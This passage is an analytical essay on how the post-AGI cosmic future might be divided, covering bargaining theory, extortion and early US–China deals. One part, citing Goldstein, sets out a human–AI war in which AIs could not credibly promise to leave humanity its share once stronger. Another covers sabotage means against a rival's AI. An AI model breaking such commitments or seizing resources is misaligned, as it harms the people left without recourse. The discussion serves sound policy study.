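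OpenAI's plans are at an earlier stage. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) reports that Altman suggested giving 5% of the company to a US sovereign wealth fund and encouraging other AI companies to do the same. This would probably need approval from Congress. OpenAI had already proposed such a fund in an April policy paper, with the returns going directly to US citizens, so people in other countries would get nothing from it. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of major AI companies, but his bill hasn't advanced.

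Once Anthropic's fund owns its shares, it should have the same legal protection as any other shareholder, but it would have little say over the company. Kahawatungu reports that the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Kahawatungu also reports that the company doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise money.

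Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance profit against the public good. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit. One of them, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, thinks the real test will come if benefiting the public becomes costly.

If a company ended up with 80 of the 100 units and divided them among its shareholders in proportion to their holdings, a 5% stake would bring in 4 units, or about 800 million galaxies. But shareholders would get this only if the company honoured their claims at a time when it might be more powerful than any court. Mohseni points out that if a law still binds the strongest party, some person or machine must be enforcing it, and people then depend on how much that enforcer cares about them.

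## The view that the split should be agreed before anyone wins

On this view, the parties should agree on how to divide the cosmic future while nobody knows who will control it. A party that might still lose has a reason to promise to share, because the same deal would protect it if another party won, whereas a party that has already won has little reason to keep such a promise.

If the parties bargain before anyone has won and fail to agree, they compete for the prize. A party's disagreement payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, plus its chance of losing times the value of whatever losers keep.

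### Compromise and the cost of fighting

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if it means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and imposing its values on everything within reach. If each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, the race is worth 50 to each in expectation.

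The ecologists may care more about the variety of species and large animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes each side would value this arrangement at about 60. Both would do better than by racing, because each gives up what matters least to it.

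If the two sides wanted exactly opposite things, no arrangement could give both more than 50, but they might still prefer a deal to war. War gives each side some chance of winning the whole pot, minus the losses from fighting. A deal gives each side a guaranteed share without those losses, so some deal is always better for both. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on this observation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

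The defaults of 60 and 20 in the 100-unit example could come from a contest of this kind. Suppose one side has a 70% chance of winning all 100 units, the other has a 30% chance, and fighting would cost each of them 10 units. The first side expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and the second expects 30 − 10 = 20. An equal split of the surplus gives them 70 and 30, which matches their chances of winning. Tomasik credits Fearon with the result that states with perfect information should settle at roughly each side's chance of winning. The match is exact only if fighting costs both sides the same. If it cost the stronger side 5 units and the weaker side 15, an equal split of the surplus would give them 75 and 25.

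Wars happen even though a deal should always be available. Goldstein's first explanation is that the parties disagree about their odds of winning. If both sides in the example thought they had a 70% chance, each would want at least 60 of the 100 units, and no deal could satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought a war.

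A side's odds of winning also depend on how much it might grow. Tomasik thinks the small movement to reduce wild animal suffering could grow a lot, so he wouldn't settle for too little now. He compares this choice to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and two years later its market value was below that offer.

### When both sides fear losing

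The gains in Forethought's paper on early deals come from risk aversion and don't require compatible goals or a destructive war. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of winning, and the winner gets 10,000 units while the loser gets 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. Forethought therefore gives a power with r units a payoff of log₁₀ r.

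Winning is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. An even split would guarantee each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much. Either power would prefer any guaranteed share above 1% of the total to the gamble.

If the United States wins with probability p, the contest is worth 4p to it and 4(1 − p) to China. Half the total is worth log₁₀ 5,000, or about 3.70, to either power. The United States therefore prefers an even split to the contest if p is below about 92%, and China does if p is above about 8%. The table shows how many guaranteed units each power would value as much as the contest. The last column applies Nash's solution to the same payoffs.

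| US chance of winning | Contest is worth, to the US | Contest is worth, to China | Do both prefer an even split to the contest? | Nash's split (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes | 5,000 and 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | Yes | 8,850 and 1,150 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | No | 9,380 and 620 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | No | 9,850 and 150 |

At odds of 90 to 10, both powers would still prefer an even split to the contest, but they wouldn't necessarily agree on one, because the favourite can hold out for much more. Even an underdog with only a 1% chance of winning does far better by bargaining than by fighting.

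These gains disappear if both powers value resources linearly, unless the contest itself wastes resources, as war does in Fearon's model. Without such waste, the contest is worth the average of 10,000 and 1, or 5,000.5 units, and an even split is worth 5,000. Tomasik describes agents who would prefer to fight, though he thinks they are rare. An agent that values a brain by the square of its size, for example, would value an even chance of all the matter in reach twice as much as a guaranteed half.

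A deal remains possible if only one power has linear wants. The other, whose payoffs are logarithmic, would accept anything above 100 units, leaving nearly 4,900 units to bargain over. Nash's solution gives the power with linear wants about 8,620 units and the other about 1,380, although they are equally likely to win. A government would therefore have a reason to seem indifferent to risk, since that could get it a larger share.

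We can only guess how states would value galaxies. Forethought simply assumes that both powers are risk-averse, agree on the odds, and expect one of them to take nearly everything if they make no deal.

### Why waiting costs both sides something

A century of delay would lose almost none of the reachable universe, but it could easily reveal who is going to win, which would reduce the surplus from a deal. At even odds, each power needs only 100 units to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. If they wait a year and learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning, the surplus falls to about 6,016 units, and once one side has won, it is zero.

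Forethought shows that the expected surplus shrinks as news arrives about who will win, whatever the starting odds. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning today, and news next year is equally likely to raise it to 99% or lower it to 81%. The surplus would then be 879 units at 99% or about 8,256 at 81%, an average of 4,568, compared with 6,016 today. The average is lower because good news for the weaker side adds less to the surplus than bad news takes away.

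Forethought finds that if the two sides always divided the surplus in the same proportions, the favourite, rather than the weaker side, would have a reason to hold out, because its gamble is worth more on average after it learns more. The weaker side can overcome this by offering the favourite a bigger share now, and both then do better by signing early.

### The temptation to reopen the deal

Suppose the two powers sign an even split and the United States then pulls ahead, so that it has a 95% chance of winning a contest. Breaking the deal is now worth 6,310 units to it, and keeping the deal is worth 5,000. Both sides could foresee when they signed that one of them might end up in this position. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals.

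Goldstein calls this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war that both sides know is wasteful. Suppose humanity would have a 70% chance of winning a war against AIs today but only a 30% chance in ten years, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting at either time. Fighting today is worth 60 units to humanity. In ten years, the AIs could expect 60 units from a war, so they would leave humanity no more than 40, whatever they had promised. If humanity can't hold them to a promise, and cares mainly about the long run, it does better to attack now. The AIs would be willing to promise it 65 units to prevent this, but nobody would believe them. A country that expected to fall behind in AI might reason the same way about attacking its rival's data centres.

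This danger depends on both sides foreseeing the shift. Goldstein expects AIs to keep growing more powerful, possibly in sudden jumps, as they gain data and computing power, and suggests capping those increases so that the balance of power changes more slowly.

### Ways to hold the leader to its word

Forethought's first proposal is that the powers grow in step, keeping the agreed proportion of resources and military strength as they expand. Each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. For this to work, each side must see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future to give up a quick gain. The SALT and START treaties limited nuclear arsenals in a similar way, with satellites and inspectors to check compliance. But missile fields are hard to hide, whereas Forethought worries that a power could build up the key AI technologies in secret.

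The powers could make a breakout harder by leaving themselves vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles for this reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) develops a version of the idea for AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each side keeps some means of disabling the other's AI, so a leader would need a much larger lead before breaking the deal was worth the risk.

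How reliable the means of disabling has to be depends on what the leader wants. With logarithmic payoffs, a leader that would otherwise be sure to win keeps an even split if breaking it carries more than about a 7.5% chance of ending up with 1 unit. With linear payoffs, the risk would have to be about 50%. The deterrent is therefore weakest against leaders with linear payoffs, who also gain least from the deal. The means of disabling also has to survive while the leader's AI improves, and the leader might use its lead to find and remove it.

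Advanced AI might let each side bind itself to a deal. A power could delegate retaliation to an AI system that would carry it out even after it had become pointless. Forethought compares this to the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear missiles, except that an AI could match its response to the size of the violation. A power could also build the deal's terms into systems able to damage its own side if it cheated. The other side would still have to verify that these systems work as described, so the monitoring problem would remain.

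The two powers might instead build a joint enforcer, such as a military under AI control strong enough to punish either one. In the past, whoever captured such a force would have captured everything, but Forethought hopes that both sides could inspect an AI they had designed together and make it hard to tamper with. Less drastically, the powers could merge functions, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, until neither can easily do without the other. Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly, which would remove much of the contest.

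Negotiating and checking compliance between galaxies could take tens of millions of years, so Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could each take their own region, or they could agree on one compromise payload and send it everywhere. With a single payload, nobody could cheat by settling more than their share. But the digital minds on board would have to keep the agreed values for billions of years, and Tomasik doubts that anyone can guarantee that.

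Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mix of these measures could work, though it admits that they may seem too strange to the people in charge. A deal can be worth making even if it isn't certain to hold. Suppose a power has even odds of winning the contest, and expects that if the deal fails, its rival will betray it and leave it with 1 unit. An even split is still better for that power than the contest if it thinks the deal has at least a 54% chance of holding.

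### Agreeing on a small share first

Forethought mentions that the powers could limit a deal to certain resources or give it an expiry date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctic resources would be worth. But an expiry date would lead both sides to race for a strong position before the renegotiation.

Limiting the amount works surprisingly well on Forethought's assumptions. Suppose the two powers agree that each will get 5% of the total whoever wins, and that the winner will take the other 90%. The winner ends up with 9,500 units and the loser with 500. At even odds, each power values this about as much as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 without a deal. Most of the benefit comes from not being left with almost nothing, because each power's payoff is the logarithm of its resources.

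The small deal is also easier to enforce. The winner gives up only 500 of its 10,000 units by honouring it, so a 0.6% risk of ending up with 1 unit if it broke the deal would be enough to make it comply. This resembles the idea that the powerful will share because they give up little by doing so, but here the leader shares because it signed an agreement while it was afraid of losing. A leader certain that it could break the agreement without consequences would still have no selfish reason to hand over even 5%.

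### What the United States and China are discussing

The talks between the US and Chinese governments are about safety. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

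After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

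None of these reports mentions a proposal to share future resources. The dialogue could still help create the conditions for one, since governments that compare methods for testing models might come to agree on who is ahead. But American policy mostly aims to improve the odds of winning. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips a few days earlier. In a speech the same week, covered in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, Trump rejected any global regulation of AI.

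AI company leaders who want to slow down have not called for a division either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have time to be careful. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on benchmarks over the past year, yet many people in the United States still think China is about to catch up. In Forethought's model, a power that feared losing would want a deal, but the people Qian spoke to responded to that fear by wanting a bigger lead.

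### Deciding too soon

The uncertainty that makes an early deal attractive also makes it easy to get wrong. Leaders would be giving away galaxies before they understood how galaxies could be used, or what their successors would value. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

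Forethought suggests several protections, mostly for private deals. Society could cap the fraction of future resources that anyone can commit early, perhaps at 10%. The parties could also agree that a later, wiser AI may cancel the deal if it judges that one side badly misunderstood the terms when it signed. Merely regretting the outcome would not be grounds to cancel. This second protection is risky between great powers. A leading power that wanted out would have a strong reason to argue that the original deal was a mistake, and by then it might control the AI that decides.

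Waiting may not lead to a more reflective decision than agreeing early, because without a deal the winner of the contest decides, and it may not reflect either. The case for waiting is much stronger if the powers can also agree not to race in the meantime.

### A guaranteed share for dictators

An even split between the United States and China would guarantee a one-party state half of the reachable galaxies, perhaps forever. Those galaxies could hold far more people than have ever lived. If the deal lasted, it would also stop anyone from coming to their aid.

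At even odds, the contest gives the same state a 50% chance of everything, so its expected share is the same as under the deal. Someone who mainly fears a single dictatorship with no outside world should prefer the deal. Forethought takes this side, arguing that even two rival systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and trade between different moral outlooks. Someone who thinks any permanent dictatorship on that scale would be a catastrophe, and a larger one only somewhat worse, should prefer the contest.

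The objection is stronger when the odds are uneven. If the democratic side has a 90% chance of winning, an even split raises the autocracy's expected share from 10% to 50%. Nash's split raises it only to 11.5%, so much of the disagreement is about the terms of the split. Forethought also suggests that deals could ban harmful uses of resources, such as building weapons. Enforcing the ban would require inspectors inside the other side's territory, which a dictator would probably resist more than a limit on the territory's size.

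### People who aren't at the table

Forethought says that in these deals all parties improve their prospects "and nobody else is hurt". In its example, the winner takes nearly everything and nobody outside the two powers gets anything, so a deal between them takes nothing from the rest of the world. But a deal could hurt other countries if they would otherwise have had bargaining power. If the two powers settle their contest first, they no longer need to outbid each other for allies, and a country that supplies chips may lose the option of selling to the rival instead.

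Early deals between the strongest parties are also weighted by power. Tomasik accepts that this is unavoidable, even though most people's idea of fairness gives everyone an equal say. The wild animals in his example are not a party to the deal. If the two movements compromise, 40% of the suffering animals remain, and the rest are spared only because the welfarists had an even chance of winning.

The two powers could include outsiders and lose little. If the United States and China set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 units for everyone else and took 4,000 each, their payoffs would fall from 3.70 to 3.60, still far above the 2 they expect from the contest. Forethought notes that they could also use some of the surplus for public goods. But nothing in the bargaining makes them share, because the rest of the world has no chance of winning that it could give up in exchange.

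## The view that threats should not count and the default should be fixed by rule

An early deal reflects each party's chance of winning, so people with no chance get nothing unless somebody chooses to include them. The fourth view rejects this basis for a division and holds that a party's share shouldn't depend on how much damage it could do to the others, and that a general rule, rather than the strongest party, should set the default. Some defenders argue that threats are unfair, and others that rational parties would refuse to reward them.

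### The trumpeter and the pianist

Richard Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, used bargaining theory to settle a dispute between two neighbours. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each can hear the other. Each would most like to play alone, but Luke prefers silence to both playing at once, while Matthew prefers both playing to silence. If they can't agree, Matthew can put up with the result better than Luke can. Braithwaite concluded that a fair arrangement would give Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

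According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls replied with a case in which Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin sonatas. By Braithwaite's reasoning, it would be fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls thought the method starts from the wrong place, because nobody had shown that the situation without an agreement was morally acceptable. He wrote that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice.

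The same complaint applies to the 100-unit example. Under Nash's optimal threats, the controller gets 75 units instead of 70 because it could hurt the others while losing little itself. It produces nothing in return for the extra 5 units.

Rawls wanted people to choose principles of justice as if they didn't know their own place in society. The parties to an early deal don't know who will win either, but they do know the odds. A power with a 90% chance of winning can therefore hold out for most of the total, which Rawls's rule would not allow.

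David Hume took a very different view in his second *Enquiry* (1751), where he imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. He believed people have rules of justice because everyone gains from keeping them, and we would gain nothing by keeping them with creatures who couldn't resist. He added that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine they stood in this position toward them, and to abandon both justice and humanity. If Hume was right, a controller that nobody could resist would owe everyone else kindness at most, and no particular share of the galaxies.

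### Bargaining from a fair start

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from bargaining between self-interested people without rewarding threats. His bargainers start from what they already hold, minus anything they gained by making someone else worse off. To decide whether you have made me worse off, Gauthier compares my situation with what I could have expected if you had been absent. He adapted this condition from John Locke, who thought people could claim land from nature if they left "enough, and as good" for others.

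Gauthier also tried to explain why strong parties would accept this. He imagined masters who realise that coercing their slaves takes a lot of resources. They offer to free the slaves in return for voluntary service on slightly better terms, and both sides gain compared with slavery. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to keep serving, because the terms were attractive only compared with coercion, which the masters have given up. Gauthier concluded that people will willingly keep only those agreements that start from a fair position. The argument is much weaker for a controller that doesn't need anyone's willing service, or that can maintain its means of coercion with very few resources.

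In the 100-unit example, Gauthier's condition removes the threat to punish, so the defaults return to 60 for the controller and 20 for the others. His formula for dividing gains, which agrees with Kalai and Smorodinsky's when there are two parties, gives the controller 70 and the others 30. The others are 5 units better off than if the threat counted. If the controller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they are 15 units better off, because it has to offer them 20 units instead of 5.

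Gauthier's condition also applies to the others' threats. They may refuse to sell chips to the controller, because this leaves it no worse off than if they had never existed, but they may not threaten to destroy what it has. In the earlier case where the controller would take all 100 units without a deal, the others won 15 units by threatening to destroy 30. Under the condition they would get nothing, so a ban on threats can hurt a weak party whose only leverage is the power to destroy.

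Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), and other critics argued that agreements for mutual advantage still favour the strong. In the example, the controller starts and finishes 40 units ahead. People with nothing to offer get nothing even if nobody threatens them, and Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind. It's also hard to see why a strong party that bargains only for its own benefit would ignore an advantage it really has.

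### Whose galaxies they were

To apply Gauthier's condition to space, we need to know when taking an unclaimed galaxy makes someone else worse off. Suppose, as before, that the others would have had 35 units if the controller had never existed, and that the 15 units they lost are now part of the controller's 60. If the controller has to return those units before the bargaining starts, the defaults become 45 and 35, and an equal split of the surplus gives 55 and 45. If it doesn't have to, the split remains 70 and 30.

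Gauthier's condition arguably lets the controller keep those galaxies. It forbids making others worse off for your own gain, but allows it when their presence would otherwise leave you worse off. A controller alone in the universe would have taken the galaxies, so leaving them for others would give it less than it would have had alone.

Both sides can make this argument. Suppose the controller would have had all 100 units without the others, and the others would have had 35 without the controller. Their no-interaction baselines then add up to 135, so no division of the 100 units can give both sides their baseline. Mohseni's comparison with life before AI avoids this conflict, but only by leaving out galaxies that nobody has reached yet.

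### Refusing to pay

The strategic argument is that if everyone knows a party never gives in to threats, nobody gains by threatening it. This argument doesn't depend on what is fair.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who each have $10,000. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob is sure that she will press it, he is better off paying. But Alice must first decide whether to commit to the threat. She gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if she thinks the chance that he will pay is more than one in three.

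A controller that makes a final offer of 5 units, and commits to a punishment that would leave it with 55, also gains only if the others are likely enough to give in. They would lose nothing by refusing, because they get 5 units either way. To give them a reason to accept, the controller has to make accepting better for them than refusing.

Refusing every offer below what you consider fair is risky, because honest people disagree about fairness. Yudkowsky has suggested a milder policy of accepting an unfair offer only so often that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose the others think 30 units is fair, and the controller offers 25 and would punish a refusal. The controller gets 75 units if they accept and 55 if they refuse, so if they accept three times out of four, it averages 70. It would also have got 70 from a fair offer, so if they accept slightly less often, it does worse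 by making the unfair one.

These policies work only if the controller knows about them in time. If it has already committed to punishing a refusal, or doesn't believe the others will refuse, it carries out the punishment. It then gets 55 units, the others get 5, and 40 are wasted.

A controller may also want to punish someone as an example. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong considers an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter can carry out the threat to deter the other nineteen from resisting, so it might even hope that somebody resists. Suppose the others in the 100-unit example are five blocs with defaults of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units. The controller could punish the smallest, giving up half a unit to do so. If the remaining four then accepted a quarter of their defaults, the controller would gain 13.5 units from them.

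The incentives reverse for a single target that faces many possible extorters, such as a government dealing with terrorist groups. The government has a reason to refuse even if refusing does great harm, because paying one group would encourage the rest, and a group that carries out its threat has no other targets to impress. If the five blocs bargained as one party, the controller would also have no one else to impress. Armstrong compares a contest between two parties to the Cold War, and thinks that neither side in such a contest has a single best policy.

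Armstrong distinguishes extortion from what he calls brinksmanship, which is threatening to wreck a deal unless you get better terms. A reputation for brinksmanship usually hurts you, because other people stop offering you deals. When a reader mentioned Walmart's pressure on its suppliers, Armstrong replied that a dominant buyer is closer to an extorter, because its suppliers can't choose to deal with someone else. A controller that was the only source of advanced AI would be in Walmart's position.

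### Telling a threat from an offer

A party that refuses threats but welcomes trade has to tell them apart. Armstrong argues that the main difference between them is the default, and Treutlein makes the same point about coercion. Suppose a controller is surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and offers to leave a gap for the Earth in return for 10 units. The offer is extortion if the sunlight belongs to the people it falls on, and a sale if it belongs to whoever builds the collectors.

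One test for a threat is whether the target would be better off if the other party had never existed. People on Earth would certainly be better off without the collectors, but this test leads back to the argument over the 35 units. Another test is whether the target would do better if everyone knew that it never paid. If the controller wants the energy and would fill the gap anyway, people would lose their sunlight by never paying, so the offer is a trade. If it would fill the gap only to get paid, a known policy of never paying protects them, so the offer is a threat.

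The second test requires knowing what the controller would have done if payment had been impossible, though it doesn't require anyone to decide who owns the Sun. The controller has an incentive to claim that it would have built the collectors anyway. A blanket refusal to give in to threats would also go too far, because it would cover a prosecutor who threatens criminals with prison. A rule that assigned ownership of the sunlight in advance would at least let both sides know what counts as a threat, even if it weren't quite the right rule.

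### Dividing so that threats matter less

Another approach is to find a method of division that gives threats less effect, so that nobody has to identify them. Treutlein points to work on this by the pseudonymous theorist Diffractor, who proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value in 2022. In a simple division like the 100-unit example, each side names the split it would like best, as long as the other side wouldn't do better by walking out, and the result is the average of the two splits. The controller would name 80 for itself and 20 for the others, and the others would name 60 for the controller and 40 for themselves. The average is 70 for the controller and 30 for the others, the same as Nash's solution.

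Threats change the split the controller can demand. The last row of the table shows a threat to harm the others until they are 200 units worse off than if they had nothing. Each split lists the controller's share first.

| What the controller can threaten | Defaults if it carries out the threat | Nash's split | ROSE split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60, 20 | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| Taking 15 of the others' units | 55, 5 | 75, 25 | 77.5, 22.5 |
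| Harm worth 200 units | 55, −200 | 100, 0 | 80, 20 |

The moderate threat works better under ROSE than under Nash's solution. When the controller proposes a split, it can leave the others only 5 units. When the others propose one, they still have to give the controller 60, because it wouldn't punish them if that left it with 55. The loss it would take by punishing them therefore never reduces its share.

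The extreme threat gets the controller everything under Nash's solution, but it works less well under ROSE. However terrible the threat is, the controller can't name more than all 100 units, and the others still get to name their own split.

Diffractor proved that a weapon has no effect on the ROSE value if its user can do the same damage whatever anyone else does, but acknowledged that threats to punish only a refusal still benefit whoever makes them. These are the threats that a controller is most likely to make.

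### Parties that do better outside the deal

Some parties may prefer to ignore a default even if it involves no threats. Treutlein gives an example with three parties. If each pursues its own goals, the first two get 5 points each and the third gets 15, because it happens to benefit from what the other two do. The first two could be rival powers and the third a country that sells to both.

One deal would give the rivals 6 points each and the third party 17, so everyone would gain. But if the rivals stop competing and cooperate only with each other, they get 8 each and the third party falls to 5, even though the rivals have threatened no one. Keeping the rivals in the deal while giving the third party its default of 15 would take 31 points, and the parties can produce at most 29.

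Treutlein therefore proposes a less generous default. Each party gets the best it could secure if the others formed whatever groups suited them, assuming that no group wastes anything just to do harm. In the example, each party's default is 5 points. He also proves that if outsiders behave this way, there is always a deal that no group would want to leave, as long as each party's payoff is a sum of what the different parties contribute to it.

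Nash's formula doesn't always produce that deal, even from the new default. In this example, it gives the rivals 7 points each and the third party 11, and the rivals would still rather have 8. A rule that guaranteed smaller countries a generous share of space could fail in the same way if the leading powers did better by making a deal with each other.

### Threats that someone carries out

In the cases so far, a successful threat only moves resources from one party to another. Forethought worries more about threats that someone carries out. In its example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

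On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Some people think suffering matters more than happiness, and others think there is a limit to how good the future can be but no limit to how bad. It might also take fewer resources to create extreme suffering than equally intense happiness. Suppose a unit of resources used to carry out threats does 50 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If the parties use 1 unit in 100 on threats and the rest well, they lose about half of the future's value. If they use 2, the future is slightly worse than nothing.

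The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth. It says there is little public writing about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Still, it finds that most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to this kind of loss, and concludes that we should try hard to prevent such threats even if that requires sacrifices. Threats could do damage even if nobody carried one out, because people with good values may be less willing to use them and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

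This complicates the advice to refuse. If the others always give in, the controller may make many threats but never has to carry one out. If they always refuse, it may make very few threats, but it will carry out some of them. A party that cares mostly about how the galaxies are shared should probably refuse, but one mainly worried about torture on a vast scale should do so only if it is very confident that refusing will deter the threat.

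Baumann has suggested a way to reduce the damage from threats that are carried out. An AI could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal about something harmless, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. If it hates the sphere as much as it hates suffering, someone who wants to extort it can threaten to make the sphere instead. If the AI refuses and the threat is carried out, the result is a harmless sphere rather than suffering. The surrogate goal doesn't protect the AI's resources, because the AI may still give in. It also works only if the extorter believes that the AI cares about the sphere.

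### Defaults set by law

Law could also settle what happens without a deal, as it usually did for the school budgets Romer and Rosenthal studied. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, China and Russia among more than a hundred others, bars countries from claiming any part of outer space. It is less clear about whether they may use what is there. A 2015 American law lets citizens own the resources they extract from asteroids, and the United States holds that this doesn't amount to claiming the asteroid. A controller could use the same argument to justify taking a star apart for its energy, which would leave no star for anyone else to claim.

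The table shows the 100-unit example under three possible rules, with the controller's units first. The figures for the rule that lets the first arrival keep everything come from the earlier case in which the controller is far ahead.

| What the law allows without a deal | Defaults | Split if both sides bargain equally | Split if the controller makes one final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective law | 60, 20 | 70, 30 | 80, 20 |
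| Nobody may take anything | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 100, 0 |
| Whoever gets there first keeps it | 95, 2 | 96.5, 3.5 | 98, 2 |
| Each side may take half | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

A complete ban on taking resources protects the weak only if they can bargain. If only the controller can make an offer, the ban leaves everyone with nothing when the offer is refused. That is the best default for the controller, which can then keep all 100 units. Guaranteed shares protect the others in both cases, because they still have 50 units if they refuse.

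It isn't obvious who should get equal shares. Treating the controller and everyone else as two equal sides is arbitrary. With one share per country, a controlling state would get about half a percent of the total. With one share per person, a company with 8,000 shareholders would get a millionth. If AI systems counted as people, they could claim most of the universe by copying themselves. People might also sell their shares for very little before they understood their value, as many Russians did with their privatization vouchers in the 1990s.

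### Who would hold the controller to the rule

Courts were strong enough to hold Romer and Rosenthal's school boards to the legal default, but a controller might be stronger than any court. The Outer Space Treaty has no enforcement body of its own, and a country can leave it with a year's notice.

Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents harmful threats, or that such a system would last. In the 100-unit example, banning threats would cut the others' share of a deal by 5 units, so they would reject a ban if they were sure of reaching a deal. But talks can fail, and failure would leave the controller with 35 units and the others with 5 if both made threats, compared with 60 and 20 under a ban. If the chance of failure is above one in four, both sides do better on average under the ban.

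A norm might work where a formal law wouldn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and others on how groups maintain norms. Not every member has to be willing to punish those who break a norm, but enough must be, and punishing usually requires some sacrifice. Punishment can also sustain almost any norm, so it wouldn't favour equal shares over letting the first arrival keep everything. To punish a controller, the others would need leverage over it, which they may no longer have.

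If the controller is a state or a company, its own officials and engineers could also help enforce the rule by refusing to help break it, although their refusal will matter less as AI takes over their work. Developers could also train AI systems not to make threats or take more than the legal share, whoever gives the orders. They would have to do this before anyone had won, and in a way that the winner couldn't undo by retraining.

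## What happens in practice when one side has the better default

Setting the default by rule is worthwhile only if the default changes what people get. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a proposer with the sole right to make an offer gains when the other side's default gets worse. Oregon's school budgets provide a test of this outside the laboratory, because in 1987 the state raised the default but left school boards in control of the proposals.

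### Oregon's budgets before 1987

An Oregon school district could collect property tax up to a fixed base without a vote, but it needed a majority vote to collect more. Many districts could not run their schools on that base. Education Week (1989) counted 100 districts out of 303 with no base, which had to ask voters for a property tax levy every year. If the voters refused, the schools could close. In the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Threaten District Closures* (1985), the state's superintendent of schools recalled the traditional warning: "if you don't vote for the levy, we're going to close the schools".

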